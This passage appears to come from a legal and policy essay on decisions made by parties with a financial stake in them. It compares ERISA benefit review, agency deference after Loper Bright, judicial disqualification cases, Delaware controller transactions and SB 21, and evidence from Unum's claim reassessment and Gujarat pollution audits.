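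The vote was four to three. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that politics and the bond market already protected investors well enough, much as MetLife's supporters later argued that the insurance market protected claimants. His argument is stronger than theirs in one respect, because bond buyers are often professionals who can demand higher interest from a state that breaks its promises, while a sick employee can't charge an insurer more for refusing an earlier claim.

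Blackmun's approach lies between *Glenn* and de novo review. Like the judges in *Glenn*, he still deferred somewhat to the decision-maker. But he reduced that deference solely because the state had a stake in the decision, without any sign of bad faith, and he asked whether the state could have reached its goal at less cost to the people it had promised to pay.

### Agencies' interests under *Chevron*

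While *Chevron* was in force, from 1984 to 2024, courts sometimes accepted an agency's reading of a statute when the agency had a stake in that reading. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, remarked in 1987 that deference might be inappropriate if an agency were interpreting an agreement in which it was an interested party. But in 2002 the same court applied *Chevron* to Interior Department rules on how much gas producers owed the government in royalties, and largely upheld them.

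The law professor Timothy Armstrong argued in *Chevron Deference and Agency Self-Interest* (2004) that courts should defer less to agencies' self-interested readings of statutes. *Chevron* assumed that when Congress left a gap in a statute, it meant the agency to fill it. That assumption is less plausible if the agency benefits from filling the gap one way. But nearly every agency would like more money, staff and authority, so a broad definition of self-interest would have left little room for deference. The Supreme Court took this view of agencies' interest in authority in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), where it deferred to an agency's reading of the limits of its own power. Justice Scalia wrote that courts should answer worries about foxes guarding henhouses by rigorously enforcing statutory limits in every case.

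*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the debate by overruling *Chevron*. The dispute concerned a federal rule that could require herring boats to hire and pay observers to monitor their catch, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The agency's reading of the fisheries statute moved this cost from its own budget to the boats. The Court did not rely on that shift. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the APA requires judges to use their independent judgment on questions of law, whether or not the agency has an interest.

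Judges may still learn from an agency's view. *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a case about overtime for firefighters on call at a meatpacking plant, held that such a view is more or less persuasive depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent over time. Self-interest is not on this list, but the factors guard against it reasonably well. For example, an agency that changes its reading just when the old one becomes expensive is less persuasive because it has been inconsistent.

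Ryan Mulvey and Michael Pepson argue in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) that even this respect should be narrow. They tie it to two old rules of interpretation, which give weight to readings that officials adopted soon after the statute passed and to readings they have held consistently. Mulvey was lead counsel for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, so the paper comes from one side of the argument.

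*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review agencies' findings of fact or policy choices. The APA calls for deference on both, and *Seven County* confirmed this a year later. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* describes the two decisions as complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies leading on questions such as how much groundwater modeling is enough. An agency with a stake in its decision therefore has the most discretion in choosing which studies to trust and how much evidence to demand, where outsiders find bias hardest to detect.

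### Judges who profit from convictions

If the decider is a judge, or an official doing a judge's work, a conflict of interest can be enough on its own to invalidate the decision. During Prohibition the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people for possessing alcohol and received his court costs only when he convicted. He fined Ed Tumey $100 and received $12 in costs. Half of such fines went to the village. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice William Howard Taft asked whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favor the prosecution. Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to temptation, and it made no difference that the evidence against him was strong.

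*Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) extended the rule to a mayor who kept none of the money himself. He was responsible for his village's finances, and his traffic court supplied between a third and a half of its revenue in the years the Court examined. Ohio pointed out that a convicted driver could get a completely new trial before another judge. The Court replied that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance".

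In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's Board of Optometry, which consisted of optometrists in private practice, sought to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for a chain of opticians. Corporate employees like them made up nearly half of the state's profession. The Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that the board members could not hear the cases because they could gain personally from removing so many competitors.

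Two later cases show the limits of disqualification. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a regional Labor Department official had fined a restaurant company about $103,000 for child labor violations, and the department could use such fines to cover enforcement costs. The Court found no due process violation. The fines came to less than 1 percent of the enforcement office's budget, no official's pay depended on them, and the office had been returning more unspent money to the Treasury than it collected in fines. The official was also acting more like a prosecutor than a judge, since a company that objected got a fresh hearing before an independent administrative law judge. In this case, that judge had cut the total to $18,500.

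*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) concerned private insurers that the government hired to run part of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. When a patient disputed a refusal to pay, an officer chosen by the insurer held the hearing, and the patient had no further appeal. The Court presumed that these officers were impartial and required the patients to show a disqualifying interest. They could not, because the insurers paid claims with federal money. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Williby*, finding that Aetna had no conflict in deciding claims that Boeing paid.

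### Size, directness and later review

Read together, these cases suggest that the size of a decider's stake matters in both relative and absolute terms. Monroeville relied on its mayor's court for a third or more of its income, while the Labor Department's office got less than 1 percent of its budget from fines. The $12 at stake in Tumey v. Ohio was a small sum, but it was the mayor's whole fee for the case.

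The cases differ in how directly the money reached the person deciding. The mayor in *Tumey* received it himself, and in *Ward* it went to a budget the mayor had to balance. In *Jerrico* the fines went to an office whose staff would earn the same without them. In *Schweiker* no money reached the insurers.

A later hearing before a neutral judge helps only if the first decision was in substance an accusation. In *Jerrico*, the official who first set the fine acted like a prosecutor, who may be partisan as long as the judge is not. An administrative law judge then looked at the fine afresh before it became final. In *Ward*, the mayor held a trial, so he had to be neutral from the start, and a new trial did not cure the problem.

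An insurer that both decides and pays claims would do badly under these tests. Its claims together determine its profit, and the company that decides keeps the money, although the individual reviewer may see none of it. A court reviews the denial later, but it defers to the insurer if the policy has a discretionary clause. Such a clause removes the protection provided in *Jerrico*, where a judge decided the fine anew. Due process binds governments, not private insurers, so courts do not disqualify MetLife.

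Disqualification works best when someone else can make the decision. Ohio, for example, could send drunk drivers and bootleggers to another court. Disqualification works poorly when only the conflicted party has the knowledge or legal authority to decide, so judges scrutinize that party's reasons instead.

### Whether agencies are a good model for benefits

Justice Breyer drew on this body of law in *Glenn*. *Universal Camera* had made the examiner's disagreement a factor in judging the Board's evidence without fixing its weight, and he treated an insurer's conflict the same way. Chief Justice Roberts called this a "strained analogy" and said the way courts review agencies had "little to nothing" to do with identifying benefit decisions that a conflict had influenced. The Court had already refused in *Firestone* to borrow a deferential test from labor law. Even the government, whose position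 the majority largely adopted, had noted "key differences" between benefits and administrative law.

Roberts was right about the differences. A federal agency acts under a statute, answers to elected officials and usually makes no money from its decisions. *Universal Camera* did not involve a financial conflict. The examiner's report in that case was evidence about the facts of the dismissal, whereas MetLife's dual role was not evidence about Wanda Glenn's heart condition.

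The majority claimed less than Roberts's criticism suggests. Breyer acknowledged that agency factfinding was "a somewhat different context". He used administrative law to show that judges can weigh several considerations together without a formula, and trust law to show that a conflict is one of them. On that narrow point Breyer is more persuasive, since judges have worked with *Universal Camera* for decades. But this does not answer Roberts's further complaint that a conflict, unlike an examiner's report, gives a judge nothing specific to weigh.

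Since 2024, the comparison has raised the question of why private administrators keep a deference that the Labor Department has lost. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both *Conkright* and *Loper Bright*. The legal explanation is that plan documents grant discretion expressly, while *Chevron* inferred it from statutory silence, and that the APA assigns legal questions to judges. That explanation is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on grants that employers and insurers write for themselves.

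Wells recommends that the Labor Department respond to the loss of *Chevron* by writing more persuasive rules and by reinforcing administrators' discretion under *Firestone* through guidance and model plan language. Reinforcing that discretion might make outcomes more predictable for employers, but it would also move authority from the agency, which pays no claims, to companies that do.

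## Self-interested transactions in corporate law

Company directors also make decisions with other people's money. The most influential American rules on those decisions come from Delaware, where many of the country's largest companies have incorporated. Delaware judges rarely question an informed decision by directors who had nothing to gain from it. But if directors or a dominant shareholder stand on both sides of a deal, they may have to prove that it was fair. Justice Breyer declined to put that burden on insurers in *Glenn*.

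### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule is a presumption that disinterested directors who informed themselves acted loyally and in good faith. Suppose a board buys a factory for $50 million and a shareholder sues because he thinks it was worth only $30 million. The judge will not ask what the factory was worth unless the shareholder first overcomes the presumption. The reasons for this deference resemble those in *Conkright*. Shareholders elected the directors, who know the business better than a judge does. Directors who had to pay for every decision that turned out badly would also avoid risks worth taking.

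Carelessness can defeat the presumption. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may be personally liable for gross negligence in reaching a decision. The state legislature responded by letting companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, which left disloyalty as the main ground for holding directors liable for damages.

Under nineteenth-century common law, a shareholder could argue that a conflict of interest by itself made a deal void or voidable, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144*. Delaware later ended that argument by statute, and judges instead asked whether the deal was fair.

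The conflict is hardest to deal with when a company does business with its controlling shareholder, usually someone who holds more than half the votes. Justice Gary Traynor explained why in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Judges normally defer to the board and the disinterested shareholders, but a controller can influence both. It can replace directors who refuse a deal, and the other shareholders may fear retaliation if they vote no. A controller may usually vote its shares as it likes, but it owes the minority a duty of loyalty when it uses its control over the company's decisions.

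### Entire fairness

Justice Andrew Moore's opinion in *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983) is the classic statement of what a conflicted party has to prove. In 1975 the Signal Companies bought 50.5 percent of UOP, an industrial company, for $21 a share. Signal chose six of UOP's thirteen directors, and James Crawford, a longtime executive of a Signal subsidiary, became UOP's president. In 1978 Signal still had spare cash and decided to buy out the other shareholders.

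Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, used UOP's data to study the purchase. They concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's market price had been $14.50, and Signal proposed $20 to $21. Crawford called this "generous" and never asked for more than $21. UOP's board approved the deal within four business days. Its bank, Lehman Brothers, gave its opinion in a letter that the price was fair, but the draft it brought to the board meeting left the price blank. Neither UOP's outside directors nor its shareholders saw the Arledge-Chitiea study. Holders of 51.9 percent of the minority shares voted for the merger.

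A former shareholder, William Weinberger, sued. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, ruled for Signal, and the Supreme Court reversed. Moore wrote that anyone who stands on both sides of a transaction "has the burden of establishing its entire fairness". The shareholder must first allege specific conduct that made the deal unfair, and the conflicted party must then prove that it was fair. If a majority of the minority shares approve the deal in an informed vote, the shareholder must instead prove that it was unfair. But whoever relies on the vote must show that the voters had all the material facts.

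Signal could not show this. Its own officers' study put the return on the investment at 15.7 percent if Signal paid $21 a share and 15.5 percent if it paid $24. The extra $3 a share would have hardly mattered to Signal, but it would have given the minority more than $17 million. Moore called the vote "meaningless" because the voters had not known about the study.

Entire fairness has two parts, which the court considers together. Fair dealing covers the timing of the deal, who initiated and structured it, how the parties negotiated, what they disclosed to the directors, and how they obtained the approvals. Fair price covers everything that bears on the value of the shares, including assets, market price, earnings and prospects. Moore added that price may outweigh the other factors if there was no fraud.

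On dealing, Moore found that Signal had set the timetable, that the negotiations were "modest at best", and that two directors, Arledge and Chitiea, had used UOP's information against its shareholders. He reached no conclusion on price. Weinberger's expert had valued the shares at $26 or more, partly by estimating future cash flows, and Arledge and Chitiea had also concentrated on UOP's earning potential. The trial judge had rejected the expert's method because Delaware courts traditionally used another. Moore sent the case back for the judge to weigh the evidence by modern methods.

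A judge who followed Justice Scalia's approach in *Glenn* and asked only whether the price was reasonable might have upheld the deal, since $21 was about 45 percent above the market price. That test would have missed the fact that the controller withheld from the other side's negotiators the best evidence of what it would pay. A price can be within the reasonable range and still be lower than honest bargaining would have produced.

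### What independent approval changes

In a footnote, Moore wrote that the result "could have been entirely different" if UOP had appointed its outside directors as an independent committee to negotiate with Signal. Lawyers who planned such deals began to use committees, votes by the minority shareholders, or both. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that approval by an informed vote of the minority shareholders moved the burden of proof to the shareholder who was suing. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), it held that approval by a well-functioning independent committee did the same. Even when the burden moved, the court still reviewed the deal for entire fairness.

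Shifting the burden of proof to the plaintiff gave defendants limited help. In a civil case, the burden decides the outcome only if the evidence is about evenly balanced. Fairness also depends on facts, so judges could seldom dismiss these suits before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A controller that had used a good committee therefore still faced years of expensive litigation.

*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called *MFW*, gave controllers a way out. In a buyout by a controlling shareholder, the business judgment rule applies if, in paraphrase:

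1. the controller makes the deal conditional on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority shareholders;
2. the committee is independent;
3. the committee can choose its own advisers and can say no definitively;
4. the committee takes proper care in negotiating a fair price;
5. the minority's vote is informed;
6. nobody coerces the minority.

The committee and the shareholder vote each cover a weakness in the other. A committee can bargain but may feel loyal to the controller, while shareholders have their own money at stake but can only accept or reject the deal they are offered. The controller has to accept both safeguards from the start, because otherwise it could withhold the offer of a vote and trade it for a lower price late in the negotiations. If a deal satisfies all six conditions, a judge can dismiss a suit against it on the complaint alone.

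*MFW* concerned a buyout, and lawyers disagreed about whether other deals with controllers needed both approvals. The Delaware Supreme Court addressed the question in *In re Match Group* (2024), a case about the dating company Match Group's separation from its controlling shareholder, IAC/InterActiveCorp. The defendants argued that one approval should be enough outside buyouts. The court held instead that entire fairness applies whenever a controller stands on both sides of a deal and receives a benefit that other shareholders do not, unless the deal meets every *MFW* condition.

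Match had used both a committee and a vote, but one committee member, Thomas McInerney, was not independent of IAC. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Entire Fairness Standard for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* describes how the trial judge accepted the committee anyway, because most of its members were independent and the plaintiffs had not shown that McInerney "infected" or "dominated" its work. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on this point, reasoning that every member must be independent because the committee replaces arm's-length bargaining. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that McInerney had influenced anyone, whereas Chief Justice Roberts would have required proof of influence from a claimant like Glenn.

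### How judges test independence

Delaware judges have examined a committee's independence most closely when it asks them to end a derivative suit. In such a suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and the company receives any money recovered. Directors normally decide whether their company should sue, but they can hardly be neutral about suing themselves.

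In 1975, William Maldonado sued ten officers and directors of Zapata Corporation on the company's behalf over stock options. The board later added two outside directors and made them an investigation committee (Quimbee, *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado*), and the committee decided that the suit should end. In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply the business judgment rule to a committee's request to dismiss such a suit. It adopted a two-step test instead, partly because directors may sympathize with colleagues they are judging.

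The committee must first prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusion. The court may then apply its own business judgment about whether the suit should continue. A law journal note from the period, *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, took this to mean that a suit could end only if the judge agreed. Later judges have treated the second step as optional, so a committee may win by passing the first alone.

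Vice Chancellor Leo Strine's opinion in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) shows how demanding the first step can be. In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares at $30 or more. One of them, the chief executive Lawrence Ellison, sold about $894 million worth. On March 1 Oracle announced that its quarterly earnings would miss its forecast, and its share price fell 21 percent in a day, to $16.88. Shareholders alleged that the four directors had traded on inside information.

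Oracle appointed two Stanford professors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, to investigate. Neither had been on the board when the sales took place. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the committee wrote a 1,110-page report recommending that the case be dropped. The committee found that nobody at Oracle had reliable information in January that the company would miss its forecast, and that Ellison had kept 98 percent of his shares. A federal court had dismissed a related suit three times, which gave the report some support.

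The report also described the committee members as independent, and mentioned only modest links between the defendants and Stanford. Other links emerged when the plaintiffs obtained documents and testimony:

- Michael Boskin, one of the four sellers, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest and belonged to the same research institute.
- Donald Lucas had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money and chaired the institute's advisory board. A family foundation that he chaired had given another $11.7 million.
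- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million, and he had been considering a $170 million scholarship program at the university.

Strine accepted that both professors had tenure, had no fundraising duties, and would not lose their jobs by recommending a lawsuit. He still refused to end the case, because recommending a lawsuit would have meant accusing a colleague and two of their university's large benefactors of something close to a crime. He found the possibility that this had biased them "too substantial for this court to ignore". He did not have to decide whether they were actually biased or whether their conclusion was reasonable.

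This is closer to *Tumey v. Ohio* than to *Glenn*, because the ties, like the mayor's fees, were enough without proof that they had influenced anyone. The report's length did not help the committee, since a subtle bias is as hard to find in 1,110 pages as in the insurer's file in *Bernitz*. The committee also had the burden of proof, so doubt counted against it, whereas in benefits cases doubt about bias usually counts against the claimant.

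### Senate Bill 21

*Match* was the rule for most deals for less than a year. In March 2025 the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), known as SB 21, amended the state's corporate code. If a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder meets the statute's conditions, courts may not block it or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty. Most deals now need only one approval. Going-private deals, in which the controller buys out the remaining shareholders, still need both approvals.

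| Independent approval | After *Match* (2024) | SB 21, most deals | SB 21, going-private deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Entire fairness; controller has the burden | Deal must be fair | Deal must be fair |
| Committee only | Entire fairness; shareholder has the burden | Protected | Deal must be fair |
| Minority vote only | Entire fairness; shareholder has the burden | Protected | Deal must be fair |
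| Both | Business judgment rule, if both were conditions from the start | Protected | Protected |

SB 21 also made each approval easier to obtain. A committee needs at least two members, and the board must have determined that each one is disinterested. If a judge later finds that the board was wrong about one of them, the approval still counts if a majority of the disinterested members voted for the deal. McInerney's presence would therefore no longer disqualify a committee. On a committee of three with one compromised member, both of the others would have to approve.

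Judges must presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome this presumption, and nomination or election by the controller is not enough by itself.

Approval by minority shareholders now takes a majority of the votes they cast, where *MFW* had required a majority of all minority shares. At UOP, holders of only 56 percent of the minority shares voted, so under the new rule just over 28 percent could have approved the deal. The deal must be conditioned on the vote by the time it goes to shareholders, but no longer from the beginning of negotiations.

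The Stanford ties in *Oracle* could still count under SB 21, since its definition of a material relationship includes professional and "other" ties that would reasonably impair a director's judgment. But they would be harder to prove if such a committee had approved a deal with a controller. The shareholder would have to allege detailed facts at the outset, and in *Oracle* most of the facts came out only after the plaintiffs could demand evidence. SB 21 also limits the records shareholders can inspect before suing mostly to formal documents such as minutes, board materials and directors' independence questionnaires. A questionnaire might list a director's employer but not the employer's donors.

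### The Clearway transaction

Clearway Energy, Inc. bought an asset tied to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder, Clearway Energy Group. The agreed price was $107 million, which had risen to $117 million by closing. A committee of directors approved the purchase, and a board with a conflicted majority had deemed those directors independent. The minority shareholders did not vote on it. One of them, Thomas Rutledge, sued six weeks after the governor signed SB 21, alleging that the company had overpaid.

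Under *Match*, the committee's approval would not have ended the case. If Rutledge could show a flaw in the committee, such as one member who depended on the controller, Clearway Energy Group would have had to prove that the price and the process were fair. If the committee was sound, Rutledge would have had to prove unfairness. Either way, he would probably have got past a motion to dismiss and been able to ask how the committee bargained and why the price rose by $10 million. To get the business judgment rule, the controller would also have needed a minority vote, agreed to at the outset.

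Under SB 21, the committee's approval may be enough to protect the controller. Suppose a judge would have valued the asset at $100 million. Under the old rule, the controller could have owed Clearway the $17 million difference. Under SB 21, it owes nothing if the committee's members knew the material facts, had authority to negotiate and to refuse, and approved the deal in good faith without gross negligence. Rutledge can win only by successfully challenging the committee's approval, and even then the controller can still defend the price as fair.

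The law applied to Rutledge's suit even though the deal had closed before it passed, because the legislature made it retroactive except for cases brought by February 17, 2025. Rutledge argued that the law was unconstitutional, first because the state constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its traditional powers and the legislature had reduced them by barring its remedies. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim on February 27, 2026. Traynor distinguished SB 21 from an earlier statute that had tried to send some wives' claims for support to a family court with a weaker remedy. Under SB 21, Chancery still hears suits like Rutledge's and decides whether a deal meets the new conditions. Rutledge's theory would also have cast doubt on the legislature's earlier changes to corporate duties, such as the exemption that followed *Van Gorkom*.

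His second claim was that the law had taken away his existing right to sue. Traynor answered that he could still sue, though under a less favorable standard, and that nobody has a property right in the law staying the same. Even if the law had extinguished a right, it only had to be reasonably related to a permissible aim. The court did not decide whether the Clearway committee met the conditions or whether $117 million was a fair price.

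### The case for and against one approval

Supporters of SB 21 mainly cite predictability. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) welcomed the ruling because it makes planning easier after several years of upheaval over how courts review conflicted deals. A company that can settle the standard of review in advance by appointing a proper committee also avoids the cost of entire fairness review.

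That cost can be large even when nothing is wrong. Oracle bought the software company NetSuite in 2016, when Ellison owned a substantial stake in both. Shareholders alleged that he had made Oracle overpay. As the Delaware Supreme Court recounted in 2025, the parties litigated for more than five years, with six pretrial decisions and a ten-day trial, before the trial court found that Ellison had not tainted the committee's negotiations. Oracle's shareholders indirectly paid for much of that litigation. The case is also less helpful to supporters because nobody outside the company could have been confident about the committee before the evidence came out.

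Governor Matt Meyer said the bill would help Delaware remain the best place to incorporate, according to Klehr Harrison (2025), and *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, refers to worries about "DExit", or companies leaving for other states. But Delaware collects taxes and fees from the companies it attracts, and controlling shareholders have much say over where a company incorporates. The state thus has a financial reason to please the people its courts are supposed to restrain. This is a reason to give little weight to the legislature's view that the balance is fair, though it does not make the law a bad one.

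The main objection is that a controller can influence a committee. The controller can elect the board that chooses the committee's members, and those members may hope to stay on the board or be used to agreeing with the controller. Mitchell (2023) argued, before SB 21, that Delaware's courts had never really stopped deferring to directors after the 1980s, but had come to trust procedures instead of managers. SB 21 fits this description well, since courts no longer review a deal's substance once the procedure is complete.

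A committee is a stronger safeguard than most that courts accept in benefits cases. An insurer that has a separate appeals unit or walls off its claims staff still makes the final decision, whereas a committee under SB 21 must have the power to reject the controller's transaction. The weakness is that the board first judges whether the committee's members are independent, even when most of the board is conflicted, as Rutledge alleged of Clearway's, and judges must presume that a listed company's board was right. A rule that accepted one approval but made the controller prove the committee's independence, as *Zapata* does for committees that end lawsuits, would keep much of the cost savings. It would be less predictable, because judges would sometimes reject a committee after the deal had closed.

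SB 21 also lets the controller choose between two safeguards, a committee or a vote of disinterested stockholders, and the committee is easier to influence. The stockholders who vote will bear the loss if the price is wrong, and the controller cannot pick them. Although a controller who is confident of the price risks little by asking for a vote, one with something to hide has good reason to prefer a committee.

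## Evidence on what happens when the party that pays also decides

Judges and legislators have written these rules mostly by reasoning about incentives. To check that reasoning, someone with less at stake has to review the same decisions, which rarely happens on a large scale. Regulators made one American disability insurer reopen claims it had denied, and economists arranged a similar test for pollution auditors in India.

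### Unum's denied disability claims

A 1999 merger created UnumProvident, now called Unum. The company said it had a third of the US disability insurance market, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. In 2004, a Massachusetts court criticized a pattern of denials by its subsidiary First Unum.

An October 1995 internal memo at Provident, one of the merged companies, called ERISA's advantages to the company in lawsuits "enormous". It listed the absence of juries and punitive damages, the usual limit on recovery to the benefit itself, and the possibility of "a deferential standard of review". DeBofsky, who represents claimants, quoted the memo to the U.S. Senate in *Testimony Before the Committee on Finance* (2010). The memo shows that Provident understood the law, but it doesn't show that the company denied claims because of it.

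John McCauley ran the tax department at the auction house Sotheby's when doctors found he had advanced colon cancer in 1991. Treatment saved his life but left him with kidney damage, chronic diarrhea and almost constant pain. First Unum denied his disability claim in 1995, relying on brief answers from his doctor that ruled out heavy lifting and longer hours. McCauley appealed with a detailed memorandum about his condition, which his doctor later confirmed was accurate. First Unum replied that it already knew about these problems, but its nurse had set the memorandum aside because no physician had signed it, and nobody told McCauley the signature was missing. The company also told him that its physician had reviewed his records, when no physician had.

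In 2006, a trial judge upheld First Unum's denial of McCauley's benefits. Judge John Walker reversed that ruling for the Second Circuit in *McCauley v. First Unum Life Insurance* (2008) and awarded McCauley his benefits, thirteen years after he first claimed them. Walker thought the first denial was reasonable on the evidence the company then had, but found its rejection of McCauley's appeal deceptive. He also gave weight to First Unum's history, including more than thirty cases in which judges had found its denials unlawful.

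In 2003 insurance regulators began a joint examination of the company, which every state eventually joined. They criticized four practices, which Insurance Journal's *Multi-State, $120M Agreement with UnumProvident Requires Reassessing Claims Back to 1997* (2004) listed. In paraphrase, the company:

- relied too heavily on its own medical staff to justify denying or ending benefits;
- interpreted reports by claimants' doctors and independent examiners unfairly;
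- failed to consider the whole of a claimant's medical condition;
- put an inappropriate burden on claimants to justify their eligibility.

Most of these could pass for judgment calls in a single claim file. The regulators could see the pattern because they examined the company's practices as a whole, which a court reviewing one claim seldom does.

Under the November 2004 settlement, the company paid a $15 million fine, added three directors to its board and agreed to reassess old claims. Regulators could fine it another $145 million if it did not carry out the plan. California settled separately in 2005 for an $8 million fine and $75 million set aside for old claims, according to ThinkAdvisor's *California Forces Changes In LTD Definitions* (2005). The company did not accept California's description of its past practices, according to Insurance Journal's *UnumProvident Enters Settlement*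 (2005).

The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Report of the Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2008) gives the outcome of the reassessment. The company mailed 290,903 notices to people whose benefits it had denied or ended, generally between January 1997 and January 2005. About 79,400 asked for a reassessment, and 23,190 of them completed the forms. A new unit of experienced claims staff then reconsidered those claims under the regulators' supervision.

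| | Group policies | Individual policies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials reversed in whole or part | 8,911 | 761 | 9,672 |
| Share of reassessed claims | 45.1% | 22.1% | 41.7% |
| Benefits paid or set aside | $558.6 million | $117.6 million | $676.2 million |

The reversals were worth about $70,000 each on average. The 41.7 percent reversal rate covers only the 8 percent of notified people who completed the process, so it is not the company's error rate. The reversed claims come to 3.3 percent of all those notified. The share of wrong denials was probably higher than that, since some people with good claims must have given up on paperwork about a decision several years old. But the new unit considered current as well as old information, so some reversals may reflect evidence that the company had not seen the first time.

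In *Trust Law as Regulatory Law* (2007), the law professor John Langbein blamed the courts as well as the company, arguing that the scandal exposed a major failing in how federal judges understood their role in reviewing benefit denials. He wrote, in a passage that DeBofsky quoted, that an insurer with a stake in the outcome would use its discretion under *Firestone* to "line its own pockets by denying meritorious claims".

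### How much deference contributed

The difference in how often Unum reversed denials under group and individual policies gives Langbein's argument some support. Group policies come mostly through employers and so fall under ERISA. Policies that people buy for themselves generally fall under state law, which can expose an insurer to a jury and punitive damages if it refuses a claim in bad faith. Unum reversed about twice as large a share of its group denials as of its individual denials, as one would expect if it had been less careful where courts could penalize it less.

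This comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard of review. ERISA allows deference, but it also limits damages and rules out juries, and the 1995 memo mentioned deference last. Group and individual policies may also define disability differently, and the people who asked for reassessment may have differed. A better test would compare one insurer's decisions on similar claims before and after a state banned discretionary clauses.

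DeBofsky cited a 2005 study by the actuarial firm Milliman, which estimated that premiums would rise by no more than 4 percent if insurers lost their discretion. He considered this a small price for more secure benefits. But the figure is a forecast, and the increase could come from paying more valid claims, paying more weak ones or fighting more lawsuits. It is therefore more useful for judging whether employers would drop their plans, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Conkright*, than for estimating how many denials are wrong.

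McCauley's case shows another difficulty in measuring the effect of a standard. The trial judge and the appeals court both reviewed the denial deferentially, on the same file, and reached opposite conclusions. *Glenn* came between the two rulings, but the courts also read the medical evidence differently.

### Denied health claims and the few that people appeal

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, has the newest broad figures on health insurance. It covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. In 2024 the insurers received about 451 million claims for in-network care and denied 85 million of them, or 19 percent. Customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of the denials to their insurers, which upheld 66 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

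Customers went on to external review at least 5,881 times, about 4 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld. KFF could not calculate how often the outside reviewers sided with customers, because the government withholds counts below ten to protect privacy. Employer plans do not yet have to report these figures.

Even a complete reversal rate would be little help in estimating how many denials were wrong, because customers appeal so few. Of every 1,000 denials in the HealthCare.gov data, customers appealed about three and insurers reversed about one. If insurers decided all three appeals correctly, one of those denials was wrong and two were right, but the other 997 could all have been right or all wrong. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 99.8 percent.

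Narrowing that range requires knowing who appeals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and people appeal 10 percent of the wrong ones but only 1 percent of the correct ones, because they can tell when they have a good case. Ten of the 19 appeals should then succeed, a reversal rate of 53 percent when the true error rate is 10 percent. Now suppose 300 of the denials are wrong, and people appeal 3 percent of the correct ones but only 1 percent of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones fall mostly on people too ill to fight. Only three of the 24 appeals should then succeed, a reversal rate of 12.5 percent when the true error rate is 30 percent.

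Both patterns are plausible. People presumably appeal more when a denial looks absurd, but in a 2023 KFF survey only 40 percent of consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. An insurer's own reversals have a further weakness as evidence, because the company deciding the appeal would have to pay if it reversed the denial.

Raw denial rates are also a poor measure of bias. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denials, 25 percent were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and 36 percent were listed as "other". Only 5 percent concerned medical necessity, where a financial interest can most easily affect the decision. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, denied nearly 8 percent of requests for approval before treatment. Traditional Medicare, where no private insurer keeps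 the savings, denied about 23 percent. This does not show that the private plans were more generous, because traditional Medicare requires such approval only for a limited set of services.

The way around these problems is to check decisions chosen at random, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose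 and paid its own auditor.

Plants paid suspiciously little for audits, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. The researchers estimated that auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

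1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
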